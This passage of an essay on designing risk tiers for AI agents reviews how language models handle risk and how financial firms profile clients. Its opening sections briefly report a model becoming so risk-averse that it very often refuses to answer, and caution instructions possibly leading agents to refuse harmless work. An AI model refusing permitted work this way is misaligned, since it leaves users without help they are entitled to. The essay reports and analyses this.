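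Newer models' attitudes to risk look steadier, though perhaps for an uninteresting reason. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as perfect risk neutrality in this test. Rewording the question in dozens of ways made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5's valuation varied by about 0.9 tokens across most of the rewordings, and by about 1.5 depending on whether it saw the choices together or one at a time.

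Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steady models calculate each option's average value and pick the larger one, so their consistency may come from arithmetic rather than a stable risk preference. But even GPT-5.6 Sol gave up about 8% of the average value for certainty when the gamble was worth $10 million.

Providers can also change a model's attitude to risk without meaning to. Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest conduct, none of which taught investing. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The extra caution persisted even when they prompted the models to be risk-loving. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 was more risk-averse than Opus 5, to the point of very often refusing to answer. A user whose tier switched between the two models would have got an agent with a different attitude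 to risk under the same tier name.

### Whether they keep to an assigned one

The easiest way to create a cautious tier is to write "be cautious" into the agent's instructions. This readily changes how a model answers a questionnaire. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test from financial planning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one.

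Precise settings were much harder to achieve. When the team put sample choices into the prompt to make a model copy a particular attitude, the match didn't improve as the number of examples rose to 40. Further training did work, and with the better of two methods, models agreed with the target on 85% to 98% of new choices between two lotteries. However, the training data were mostly financial, and attitudes to health, social and ethical risks moved much less. A provider that trained its cautious tier on investment choices might therefore end up with an agent that is still careless with email.

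Changing a model's questionnaire answers doesn't necessarily change its behaviour either. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of four open models while the models answered questionnaires and played two games, one in which they turned over cards and one in which they pumped up a balloon that might burst. Adjustments derived from descriptions of a risk-taking personality changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but changed their behaviour in none of 40. Adjustments derived from a model's own choices in a game changed its behaviour in all 16 tests, but only 7% of the effect carried over to the other game.

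Other experiments have had more success with personas. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B looked for food in places where richer spots carried a greater risk from predators. It received eight personas in turn, each with a stated attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it, and it took more risks as the personas became more risk-seeking. The results may differ because some wording bears more directly on the task. Kocielnik and colleagues' own task instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, changed behaviour in 11 of 16 tests, but only about a third of that effect remained once the team removed cues such as a push towards larger quantities.

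Instructions about risk can also change behavior they shouldn't affect. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. Without special instructions, the models underbid by an average of 2.67. When told to be risk-averse, they underbid by 4.71, and Claude overbid by 8.40 when told to seek risk. An agent told to be cautious might likewise refuse harmless work.

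The same instruction doesn't produce the same tier in every model. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and Llama start from different investor profiles and shift by different amounts when given personas. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) reports that slight changes to a prompt's wording had large and unpredictable effects on how agents gambled, while adjusting the model's internal activity changed their gambling more smoothly.

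A label can also lead a model to neglect other information. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four GPT models recommend portfolios for 1,000 invented clients who differed in age, income, investment horizon and stated risk tolerance. In most of the models, risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the recommendation, and income had very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the facts more evenly. If a provider describes a user to an agent as "aggressive", the agent may give that word more weight than the fact that the user shares the server with colleagues.

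### What a tier has to specify

Limits enforced by software avoid most of these problems. If the payment system blocks spending above $50 a week, the limit holds regardless of the model's tendency to take risks or the wording of the prompt. Providers should define each tier mainly by such limits. They can then measure how the agent takes risks within those limits and publish the results, instead of promising an attitude to risk that the model may not consistently show.

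A usable description has an entry for every control. The right-hand column below is an invented example of a moderate tier for the email and shopping assistant.

| Control | What the tier must specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Which actions trigger a prompt, and what the user can decide then | Any message to a new recipient; the user can edit, approve or reject it |
| Reach | Tools, accounts and data | This year's mail and one shopping site; no other files |
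| Spending | Limits per purchase and per period, and what enforces them | $20 per purchase and $50 a week, enforced by the payment card |
| Irreversible actions | What the agent can never do, and how long users have to undo the rest | No permanent deletion; binned mail stays recoverable for 30 days |
| Risk attitude | How the agent chose in realistic tests, and with what odds | Picked the non-returnable bargain in 12 of 100 test purchases |

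The first four entries cover what the agent can do, and the fifth covers what it tends to do. If any entry is blank, it will be settled by the provider or by the model's existing tendencies.

Where a provider has to rely on instructions, stating concrete consequences probably works better than using adjectives. Mikaelson and colleagues compared scenarios in which the bad outcome was just a smaller number, such as lower revenue, with scenarios in which it triggered a stated event, such as a bridge closing. On a common scale, rewording shifted the models' choices by 0.15 to 0.24 in the first kind and by only 0.01 to 0.06 in the second. They tried just three cases of each, so the result is only suggestive, but it supports an instruction like "never let the balance fall below $500, because the rent payment will bounce" over "be careful with money".

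The description also needs a date and a model version. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. Ouyang and colleagues warn that an unannounced model update can disrupt a system that a firm has tuned to the old model's tendency to take or avoid risk. The same reasoning applies to a user's choice of tier, so if the provider adds a payment tool in June, it should ask people who picked the tier in March to choose again.

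## Finding out how much risk a person wants

A user can read a full description of every tier and still not know which one suits her. A financial firm would ask a client how much risk she wants and then suggest a category. An agent's provider could do the same, as long as the user has a reasonably steady preference and the provider's questions can reveal it.

Researchers disagree about whether people have a lasting preference for a certain level of risk. Economists usually assume that one attitude to risk shapes all of a person's choices, including those about money and health. Psychologists are more divided, and some think people form a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. If the attitude is a lasting trait, people should give similar answers when asked months apart, and different measures of it should rank them in a similar order.

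### Three ways to measure it

| Method | What it uses | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A person's rating of herself | "How willing are you to take risks, in general?", from 0 to 10 |
| Choices between lotteries | Her choice between gambles with known odds | Which would you rather have: a 40% chance of $2.00 and a 60% chance of $1.60, or a 40% chance of $3.85 and a 60% chance of $0.10? |
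| Past behaviour | What she has already done | On how many occasions did you drink alcohol in the past week? |

The self-report question comes from a long-running German household survey. In *Individual Risk Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) analysed the answers of about 22,000 adults. The most common answer was 5, and about 7% of people chose 0.

The lottery question is one row of a menu from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). All ten rows offer the same four prizes, but the chance of winning each option's better prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payout chooses the safer option in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one. A more cautious person switches later, so the number of safe choices measures her caution.

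Surveys mostly measure past behaviour by asking people how often they do something risky, while a financial firm can check a customer's actual trades. Economists use "stated preference" for what people say they want and "revealed preference" for what their choices imply they want. A lottery played for imaginary money falls somewhere between the two, because the person makes a choice but can't win or lose real money.

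### Stability and agreement

Grable (2017), in *Financial Risk Tolerance*, describes any test score as a true score, which nobody can observe, plus an error. Researchers can estimate the size of the error by giving the same people the same test again weeks or months later and correlating the two sets of scores, a method called test-retest. A correlation of 1 means the first set predicts the second exactly, and a correlation of 0 means it doesn't help predict the second. Researchers also compare different tests meant to measure the same thing. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, give the customary standards as correlations of 0.8 for a repeated test and 0.5 for two different tests.

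Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of room for error, because one set of scores then accounts for only 25% of the variance, or spread, in the other. Suppose a firm uses two questionnaires with this correlation, and splits its customers into a cautious half and a bold half with each. If the scores follow a bell curve, the questionnaires will put about two thirds of the customers in the same group, compared with half by chance.

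Low agreement doesn't always mean that two tests measure different things, because random error pulls the correlation down. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction:

correlation without error = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in a test's scores that isn't random error. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation between their scores is half the true one.

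### What 358 measures show

The largest body of evidence comes from Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They collected 33 long-running surveys that questioned the same people more than once, with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. They calculated more than 74,000 correlations between repeats of the same measure and more than 65,000 between different measures.

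| Type of measure | Average reliability | Most and least reliable domain | Average correlation with others of its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported willingness | 0.61 | Recreation 0.66, work 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | Smoking 0.91, ethics 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Lotteries and similar tasks | 0.25 | Investment 0.33, insurance 0.21 | 0.20 |

Self-reports of risk preference are fairly steady over time, though slightly less so than the major personality traits. They are steadiest in middle age, and tests with several questions are much more reliable than single questions. How steady reports of past behaviour are depends much more on the topic. Smoking is a habit, so this year's answer predicts next year's very well. But smoking also depends on addiction, and risky driving depends on having a car, so neither is a pure measure of how much risk a person wants.

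The lottery tasks did worst, although they look the most rigorous. To explain this, Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that fixed rules and stated odds may leave little room for people's ordinary tendencies, that some people may struggle with the arithmetic, and that a single session may include too few choices to average out the errors.

The measures also agree poorly with one another. The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs, which leaves about 97% of the variance unexplained, and around 0.1 or lower between measures of different types. Random error can't account for all of this disagreement. Correcting for it with the average reliabilities in the table raises a correlation of 0.1 between a self-report and a lottery task to only about 0.26, but raises a correlation of 0.20 between two lottery tasks to about 0.8. These estimates are rough because each average covers many different measures,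 but they suggest that lottery tasks may well have something in common that they mostly don't share with self-reports.

Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment that classified people as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking by three common methods: two lottery tasks and the German question. Any two of the methods gave the same category for only 55% to 56% of participants. A firm that switched from one method to another would therefore reclassify nearly half its customers, even though their attitudes to risk had not changed.

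The evidence partly supports the idea of a stable risk preference. People describe their willingness to take risks in much the same way from one year to the next, but no single quantity explains these descriptions, their gambles in experiments and the risks they take in daily life.

### Imaginary losses

Nearly every risk questionnaire asks people to imagine a gain or a loss. Holt and Laury tested whether people answer differently when the money is real. They multiplied the prizes in their menu of gambles by 20, 50 and 90, and participants made the choices once for imaginary money and once for cash.

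| Prizes | Safe choices out of ten, imaginary money | Safe choices out of ten, real money |
|---|---|---|
| Original (up to $3.85) | Not tested | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious as real prizes grew, but their choices barely changed when the prizes were imaginary. At the highest prize level, the safer option paid $144 or $180, and the riskier one paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who faced that choice for cash refused the riskier option until the $346.50 was certain.

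Critics pointed out that everyone had played for small prizes before large ones, which might have exaggerated the effect. In a second experiment, published in 2005, Holt and Laury gave each person only one version of the menu. With prizes 20 times larger, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 to 6.7 for real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 for imaginary money.

At lower stakes the difference largely disappears. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) gave four standard tasks to 1,727 students, private investors and professional investors. They paid some participants according to their choices and gave the others a fixed fee. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, paying people according to their choices made no systematic difference. The other two were both on Holt and Laury's menu, where students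 and professionals were slightly more cautious with real money at stake. The prizes didn't exceed €60, and the researchers don't claim that the result holds for larger ones.

Together, the experiments suggest that people can predict their reaction to a small loss fairly well but underestimate how cautious they would be about a large one. A user can probably say how she would feel if her AI agent ordered the wrong shampoo, but she is less likely to know how she would feel about losing ten years of photographs. This is a problem for providers, because a user's own attitude should count most when the loss is rare and irreversible. If she says she would accept a small chance of such a loss, the provider should assume that she would probably be more cautious in practice.

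### Money, health and driving

The German survey also asked people how willing they were to take risks in five areas: driving, money, sport and leisure, health, and career. Dohmen and colleagues found that the answers were strongly but not perfectly correlated across areas. Women were on average less willing than men to take risks in all five, but the gap was widest for driving and money and narrowest for career. Willingness fell with age in every area, most steeply in sport and only slightly in money.

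They then tested which questions best predicted what people did. The general question was the best predictor overall, and the only one that predicted all four behaviours they examined: owning shares, being self-employed, playing sport and smoking. For any one behaviour, though, the question about that area was a better predictor. The best predictor of smoking, for example, was willingness to take risks with one's health.

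They also compared answers to the general question with choices involving real money, in a separate experiment with 450 adults whom they visited at home. Participants chose between a coin flip for €300 and a sure amount that rose in steps from nothing to €190, and one in seven was paid according to one of their choices. People who had described themselves as more willing to take risks demanded larger sure amounts before they gave up the gamble. This result is compatible with the weak correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues report, since answers to a question can reliably separate groups of people and still be a poor guide to any one person.

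People's attitudes to financial risk are an uncertain guide to their attitudes to other risks. In one study that Zhu and colleagues review, attitudes to financial and medical risks correlated at 0.48 to 0.54, so knowing one would leave roughly three quarters of the variance in the other unexplained. The risks in email and code may be no more similar to financial risks than medical risks are, so a provider shouldn't use a customer's risk profile from her bank to set her agent's autonomy.

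### Why questionnaires predict portfolios badly

If a questionnaire captures what an investor wants, her answers should be related to what she owns. Klement, in *Investor Risk Profiling*, a 2015 review for investment professionals, concludes that the connection is slight. Standard questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the variation between investors in how much they hold in risky assets. In one of his main sources, a study of more than 180,000 Canadian brokerage accounts, the figure was 13.1%. That calculation also included income, wealth, age, gender, occupation, financial knowledge and how long people planned to invest, so their answers about risk alone can't have explained more than that.

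Whether 15% is bad depends on the standard. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, and Grable cites guidelines under which any correlation above 0.35 between a test and actual behaviour is useful. He argues that we should expect modest correlations, since no single score is likely to explain much of what people do.

Some methods also predict much better than others. *Risks*, an academic journal, published a test of three of them, *A Comparison of Financial Risk-Tolerance Assessment Methods in Predicting Subsequent Risk Tolerance* (2024). In October 2020 and again in March 2021, 365 people completed the same three assessments:

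- A scale of 13 multiple-choice questions, which add up to a score.
- A single question about how much financial risk they would take when saving or investing, with four answers from none to substantial.
- A hypothetical choice about work. They have a job that guarantees their present income for life, and can exchange it for one with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a third. Depending on the answer, a second question made the possible loss larger or smaller.

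In the second survey they also estimated what share of their savings and investments they held in shares and other risky assets.

| Method | Correlation with the same test six months later | Correlation with share of risky assets six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 13-question scale | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Single question | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Choice of job | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The scale gave the most consistent scores, but the single question predicted people's holdings about as well. On its own, the scale explains about 17% of the variance in holdings, the single question 19% and the choice of job 3%. The study calls the job choice a test of revealed preference, but it records only what people say about an imaginary job offer. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against using records of what investors have actually done.

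Answers that predict a person's portfolio only weakly may still reflect her attitude to risk, because a portfolio depends on much else. Someone willing to take risks can't hold many shares if she has no savings, and a cautious person may own many because she inherited them and never sold them. Klement himself lists other influences, including advisers, relatives and neighbours. In one study he cites, moving to a community where share ownership was 10 percentage points higher raised a person's chance of holding shares by about 4 points. People who lived through the Great Depression as young children still held fewer shares up to 40 years later.

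When a person's answers to a questionnaire don't match their portfolio, the portfolio may be what is wrong. A cautious woman might have nearly all her pension in shares because nobody has reviewed it for 20 years. Her answers would predict her holdings badly, but they would also show that the holdings need to change. A questionnaire that perfectly predicted every existing portfolio could not reveal such a mistake. Better prediction also wouldn't prove that the answers were sound, because an adviser who matched portfolios to meaningless answers would produce a strong correlation. A more informative test would be whether people whose portfolios match their answers are more likely to keep those portfolios when prices fall.

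The same caution applies to agents. Suppose a provider finds that users' answers about risk barely predict their tier. Some of those users may never have opened the menu, and others may have a tier that their employer chose. The provider would learn more by comparing answers with tiers only among users who read the descriptions and chose a tier themselves.

### Stated and revealed preference

Klement would put more weight on what investors have done. He recommends that investors keep a diary of each trade and their reason for it, and that advisers look through past transactions if there is no diary. He adds that investors can learn from their mistakes, so an old record may reflect an attitude they no longer have.

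An essay published by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, takes nearly the opposite view. It distinguishes risk tolerance, a stable and considered willingness to take risks over the long term, from short-term reactions. Past trades reflect both. If an investor sold everything in a panic, an adviser who built her portfolio around that sale would be basing a long-term strategy on a temporary reaction. The essay recommends measuring tolerance with a simple, well-tested questionnaire and using past behaviour to learn what makes the client anxious, so that the adviser can help her stay calm.

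The disagreement is over whether the past choices were good by the person's own standards. Her record is better evidence than a number from 0 to 10 if she understood her options and still approves of what she did, but not if she was frightened or had misread the terms. A list of transactions usually doesn't show which was the case, so the reasons in Klement's diary are at least as useful as the trades.

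Past choices are also more informative when the next choice resembles them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, agents that saw people's earlier choices did better than agents that followed written instructions, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. The advantage varied considerably between people. But the earlier and later choices in the study were of the same kind. A user's approval of 50 file edits is good evidence about the next file edit but very poor evidence about a payment.

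### After a loss

An investor who has just lost a fifth of her savings may want to invest more cautiously because she now thinks the market is riskier, even if her tolerance for risk hasn't changed. Klement summarises two studies that suggest this explanation. They followed people through the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 and found that people's own assessment of how risk-averse they were stayed about the same. But people saw the stock market as more dangerous once the decline had started, and as less dangerous only when prices recovered, so they became unwilling to buy just after shares had become cheaper.

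According to the CFA Institute essay, this is a reason not to rebuild a portfolio around the investor's mood. Most people who sell at the bottom of a crisis still have enough money to wait, but have run out of what the essay calls "emotional liquidity". The adviser's task is to help them through the crisis while changing the long-term plan as little as possible.

This advice doesn't fully apply to agents. Every investor has heard that share prices sometimes fall sharply, so one more fall should change a well-informed person's estimate of the risk only a little. A user can learn much more about the risk from an agent's mistakes. Suppose a provider reports one serious mistake in every 1,000 tasks, and a user sees two in her first 100. If the provider's figure held for her work, the chance of this would be less than 1 in 200. She has good reason to think the agent does worse on her files than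 in the provider's tests, perhaps because her folders are unusually disorganised. That gives her good reason to choose a tighter tier, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

A provider can separate the two explanations by asking the user how often she thinks the agent makes a certain kind of mistake and how often she would accept one. If only the first answer has changed since she chose her tier, the provider should compare her estimate with the agent's record on similar work and tell her the result. If the second has changed, she may want a different tier.

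### What to ask an agent's user

Providers should sort users into only a few categories. Suppose a provider divided users into three equal groups using a test as steady as the 13-question scale, which had a correlation of 0.74 over six months. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of users would land in the same group when retested, and only about 1 in 20 of the most cautious third would land in the boldest third. With ten groups, only about a quarter of users would land in the same one, and most of the movement between groups would be noise. With a test as unsteady as the choice between jobs, even three groups would be too many, because more than a fifth of the most cautious third would land in the boldest third on a retest.

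Self-reports are a better starting point than lottery questions, which are harder to answer and give less consistent results. A provider therefore has little reason to use lottery questions with ordinary users. Several self-report questions are better than one.

Users should also be able to answer separately for different kinds of work. The closest evidence comes from a data-sharing experiment in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025). In it, 203 people in the US imagined training a personal assistant that needed their data for jobs such as banking, planning a trip or securing their home. For each combination of data and app, they could agree always, agree this time, refuse this time or refuse always. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that people differed widely and that the same person would share her location with one app but not another. Privacy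 is only one of the risks an agent creates, but a single tier for everything would have fitted few of these people. A provider could ask one general question to suggest a starting point, then one each about code, messages and payments, and let the specific answers override the general one.

A provider can use records of a user's past behaviour to decide which questions to ask again. A user who has approved 200 prompts in a row may be content with the agent's work, or she may have stopped reading the prompts. If her past decisions fit a looser tier than her answers do, the provider should show her the difference and let her decide. It should count only decisions of the same kind. Two hundred approved file edits could justify asking whether she still wants prompts for file edits, but wouldn't justify any change to her spending limit.

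## Writing the questions and naming the tiers

A provider that asks users how much risk they want has to word the questions, convert the answers into a suggested tier and describe that tier. Financial firms have made mistakes at each step, even with customers who knew what they wanted.

The fullest list of mistakes comes from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated investment advice in the UK before the FCA. In January 2011, it published a review of 366 customer files that it had judged unsuitable over two and a half years. In 199 of them, the investments didn't match the customer's attitude to risk. The FSA also examined 11 risk-profiling tools and found that nine could give flawed results in some circumstances.

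These numbers don't measure how often advice was bad in general. All 366 files had already failed, and the FSA had chosen some of the firms because they seemed risky. It also didn't always examine tools and files from the same firms, so nobody knows how many of the 199 failures began with a bad questionnaire. Some clearly began later, as when one firm described a customer's category as having "very little" in managed funds and its adviser then recommended putting everything into a managed fund.

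### Questions people can't answer accurately

The crudest method in the review was a 1-to-10 scale from low to high risk. A customer who picked 6 might have imagined a fund that could fall by a tenth, while the firm imagined one that could fall by a third. The German survey question about willingness to take risks has the same form and works reasonably well for research, because researchers only need to compare people with one another. A firm has to choose a particular portfolio for the customer, and it can't do that from the number alone.

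Some questions asked two things at once. One form asked when the customer needed her money back or wanted to start drawing income, and offered one set of periods as answers. A retiree who wants income next month and her capital in 15 years has no correct box to tick. The question "May the agent tidy your inbox and answer routine messages?" has the same fault, since many people would say yes to the first half and no to the second.

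Another form asked customers whether they liked placing some of their money in risky investments. The question assumed they had done so before and didn't specify how much money or how much risk. A third form asked customers to choose between a safe product that returned 5% a year, a product that returned 10% but could lose up to 15%, and a split between the two. The FSA objected that the question required a lot of arithmetic and that customers might find that none of the three options fit.

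The FSA also found a form that allowed the answer "neither yes or no" to several questions and gave it a middle score. A customer might choose that answer because she doesn't understand the question, has never invested or dislikes both alternatives. The firm would record a moderate appetite for risk in each case.

A Canadian study was even more critical. In 2015, an investor panel at the Ontario Securities Commission hired PlanPlus, which makes software for financial advisers, to examine how firms profile their clients. PlanPlus surveyed about 280 firms, surveyed advisers and analyzed about 30 firms' questionnaires, according to AFS's conference summary, *Risk Profiling Approaches Used by Canadian Investment Firms* (2015). PlanPlus judged 83.3% of the questionnaires unfit for purpose, as Investment Executive's *Risk-assessment tools inadequate, study finds* reports. They had too few questions,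 confusing wording or arbitrary scoring. More than half had no way to identify clients who should hold only cash. Only 11% of firms could confirm that anyone had validated their questionnaire by testing whether it measures what it should.

PlanPlus judged the forms by their design, so the 83.3% isn't the share of clients who ended up with the wrong investments. It also sells its own profiling product. In Wealth Professional's *‘Clients need MRIs, not tongue depressors’*, its founder complains that most of the questionnaires asked only five to 15 questions. Their short length is weak evidence against them, because in one test a single question predicted people's holdings about as well as a 13-question scale. The complaints about wording and scoring are more convincing, because the FSA, which had no product to sell, had found the same faults.

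Adding questions doesn't fix bad wording either. According to a paper by three specialists, including Grable, quoted in Money Management's *Asking right questions*, a questionnaire that is too short is unreliable, and one with bad questions is invalid. Ten more questions like the one about tidying and answering would make the score more consistent but still meaningless.

### Adding up the answers

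Well-worded questions can still produce a bad profile when a firm adds up the answers. Suppose a firm asks five questions and scores each answer from 1, the most cautious, to 5, the boldest. The first four are about the customer's willingness to take risks, and the fifth is about how easily she could bear a large loss. The firm labels her conservative if her total is 5 to 11, balanced if it is 12 to 18, and aggressive if it is 19 to 25.

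| Customer | Answers | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who chose "neither" every time | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | Balanced |
| Ben | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 18 | Balanced |
| Cara | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 19 | Aggressive |
| Dev, who couldn't bear a large loss | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 21 | Aggressive |

Anna hasn't expressed any view, but the firm now believes she wants a balanced portfolio. Someone who ticked boxes at random would be rated balanced 72% of the time, so if a firm has many customers rated balanced, many of them may have been confused by the questions.

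Ben and Cara differ by one point on one question. If the firm used Charles Schwab's moderate and aggressive portfolios, that point would raise the maximum loss from about 32% to about 44%. Every cut-off creates pairs like this, and 28% of the possible sets of answers to these five questions are one point away from a different category. The firm can treat a score of 18 or 19 as undecided and talk to the customer before choosing a category.

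Dev's case is the most serious. His four bold answers outweigh the fact that he can't bear the risk. The FSA found tools that combined unrelated facts this way, including some that shut customers out of suitable categories because of their age or how long they planned to invest.

Published questionnaires can also have faulty score bands. Advisor.ca's *Evaluating risk tolerance*, a template for financial planners, scores ten questions from 1 to 5 and labels totals of 5 to 10 "very conservative". The lowest possible total is 10, so only a customer who gives the most cautious answer to all ten questions can get that label. A customer who gives the middle answer every time scores 30, the top of the moderate band, and one bolder answer would move her into the moderately aggressive band.

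The Mutual Fund Dealers Association of Canada (MFDA), which supervised firms that sell investment funds, published a sample questionnaire that avoids Dev's problem. It gives the customer a separate result for her time horizon, knowledge, objectives, ability to bear losses and attitude to risk, and the most cautious of the five results determines her profile. The MFDA's successor, CIRO, still uses this rule. In one of CIRO's examples, Sally has plenty of money but doesn't want to risk any of it, so she is rated very conservative.

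But the sample still adds up points within each group. Its attitude score combines six questions worth up to 10 points each. A customer who says she could not tolerate any loss over a year, and then gives the boldest answer to the other five, scores 50, which is enough for the most aggressive column. The MFDA says some firms' tools prevent this by stopping and assigning the safest profile as soon as a customer rejects all risk. It also tells firms to discuss contradictory answers with the customer.

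Agent providers should treat such answers the same way. If a user says the agent must never send a message she hasn't seen, the provider should make that a fixed rule, whatever her other answers are.

### Letting a model do the scoring

A provider might prefer to have a language model estimate a user's risk profile from what the provider knows about her. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on a financial version of this task. They constructed 1,720 customer profiles with 16 features, such as income, debts and investment knowledge, and used a formula to calculate each profile's correct score. Scores ran from −14 to 28, with anything up to 5 classed as conservative, 6 to 15 as moderate, and 16 or more as aggressive. The prompt included the scoring system, so the models mainly had to apply it.

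The models scored conservative profiles too high. The correct score for each was 5 or less, but GPT-4o mini gave them an average of about 7.7, which is in the moderate category, and Mistral Small gave them about 6.5. For aggressive profiles, all eight models' averages were within about a point of the study's reference value, so the errors mostly pushed customers towards more risk.

Chawla and colleagues also varied each customer's country and gender, which should have made no difference. GPT-4o's average score ranged from 10.9 for customers in China to 12.0 for those in Indonesia, and the effects of gender varied in direction. The study describes these inconsistencies as violations of AI and finance regulations. But the differences are small on a 42-point scale and would change the category only of customers close to a cut-off.

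The models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the arithmetic, but a provider has no reason to rely on that because an ordinary program can add up a score without errors. A language model is more useful for explaining a question or noticing that two answers conflict. It shouldn't fill in missing answers. As *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* notes, a model may adopt the attitude to risk that it expects its users to have, and that expectation could easily be a stereotype. Providers that let a model suggest tiers can reuse the study's test by changing only the user's name or country and checking that the suggestion stays the same.

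### What people understand by "balanced"

The firm then has to tell the customer what her category means. The FSA found that one firm described several categories as "reasonable risk", although they held quite different investments. Another firm used phrases such as "moderate variation" for portfolios with most of the money in investments that could swing widely in value. A third learned from its own research that customers thought shares were too risky for a category called "cautious".

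The FSA objected to the flattering names "progressive", "realistic" and "motivated", because customers might pick a category for what its name suggests about them. Calling an agent's loosest tier "Power user" would create the same problem. "Full access" in Codex and "Bypass permissions" in Claude Code are better because they at least describe what changes. Users can't tell from "Auto" what the agent will do or who will check it.

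A familiar word can also mean different things at different firms. The table compares the portfolios for the MFDA's sample profiles with definitions from an experiment that used the same five names.

| Name | Shares in the MFDA's sample portfolio | Risky share in the experiment's fixed definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0% | 0–20% |
| Conservative income | 25% | 20–40% |
| Balanced | 60% | 40–60% |
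| Growth | 80% | 60–80% |
| Aggressive growth | 100% | 80–100% |

A portfolio with 80% in shares is "growth" here but "aggressive" at Schwab. The steps are also uneven, since moving from conservative income to balanced adds 35 percentage points of shares and each of the next two steps adds 20. The FSA saw a worse case, in which one category allowed no shares and the next allowed more than half, leaving nothing for customers who wanted something in between.

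Kling, König-Kersting and Trautmann (2019) ran the experiment at Heidelberg University and reported it in *Investment Preferences and Risk Perception*. The 434 participants, mostly in their early twenties, each took part in one of several versions. In the main version, they first marked on a scale what share of a portfolio each name implied for the risky investment. Then, as a client, each participant chose the name that described how someone else should invest €10 for them. The risky investment had a one-in-three chance of gaining 250% and otherwise lost everything. Finally, they acted as advisers and invested for other clients, knowing only the name each client had chosen.

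Only 43.8% of clients got an amount that fitted their own understanding of the name they chose. This was partly because about half of the advisers' decisions didn't fit even the adviser's own understanding of that name. When they did, the amount was still wrong by the client's understanding 38.4% of the time, and was too high as often as too low. For any amount between 30% and 60%, some participants thought it matched "very conservative" and others thought it matched "aggressive growth".

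Real customers are more varied than students at one university, so they may disagree even more about these words. But a real adviser can ask what a client means by "balanced", which the participants could not do.

The team also tested a version with agreed definitions, in which everyone learned that each name covered exactly one fifth of the scale, as in the table. This removed the misunderstandings, but only 42.6% of clients got what they had asked for, compared with 40.7% in the most similar version without definitions. Advisers in both versions earned a bonus of 35% of the client's gains and bore none of the losses. With the definitions, 44% of advisers invested more than the client wanted and 13% invested less.

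Definitions therefore help only if the other side keeps to them. Agent providers should find this easier because they can enforce most of a tier's limits in software.

### What regulators now require

The FSA finalised its guidance in March 2011, but many firms were slow to follow it. Six years later, a former FCA specialist said that tools still gave results that didn't match clients' answers and that descriptions still failed to quantify risk, according to Financial Planning Today's *Rory Percival warns*. In Canada, CIRO itself still describes an investor with medium risk tolerance as willing to accept "some fluctuations" and "moderate losses", and gives no amounts. Wealth Professional's *Most firms favour household risk but stick to account-based defaults* reports that only 35% of Canadian firms in a recent study supplement their questionnaires with figures on risk and return.

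India has put similar requirements into law. The *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Investment Advisers) Regulations, 2013* require questionnaires to be fair and clear, without vague wording, double negatives or leading questions. They also require advisers not to give inappropriate weight to particular answers. In a March 2026 order, the regulator, SEBI, listed the rule against leading questions among those allegedly violated.

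The most detailed instructions come from ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, whose *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) cover firms that give advice or manage portfolios. Firms should avoid technical language, layouts that steer the client towards an answer, and single questions that cover several items. They should also check the answers for contradictions, such as little experience combined with an aggressive attitude to risk, and contact the client to resolve them.

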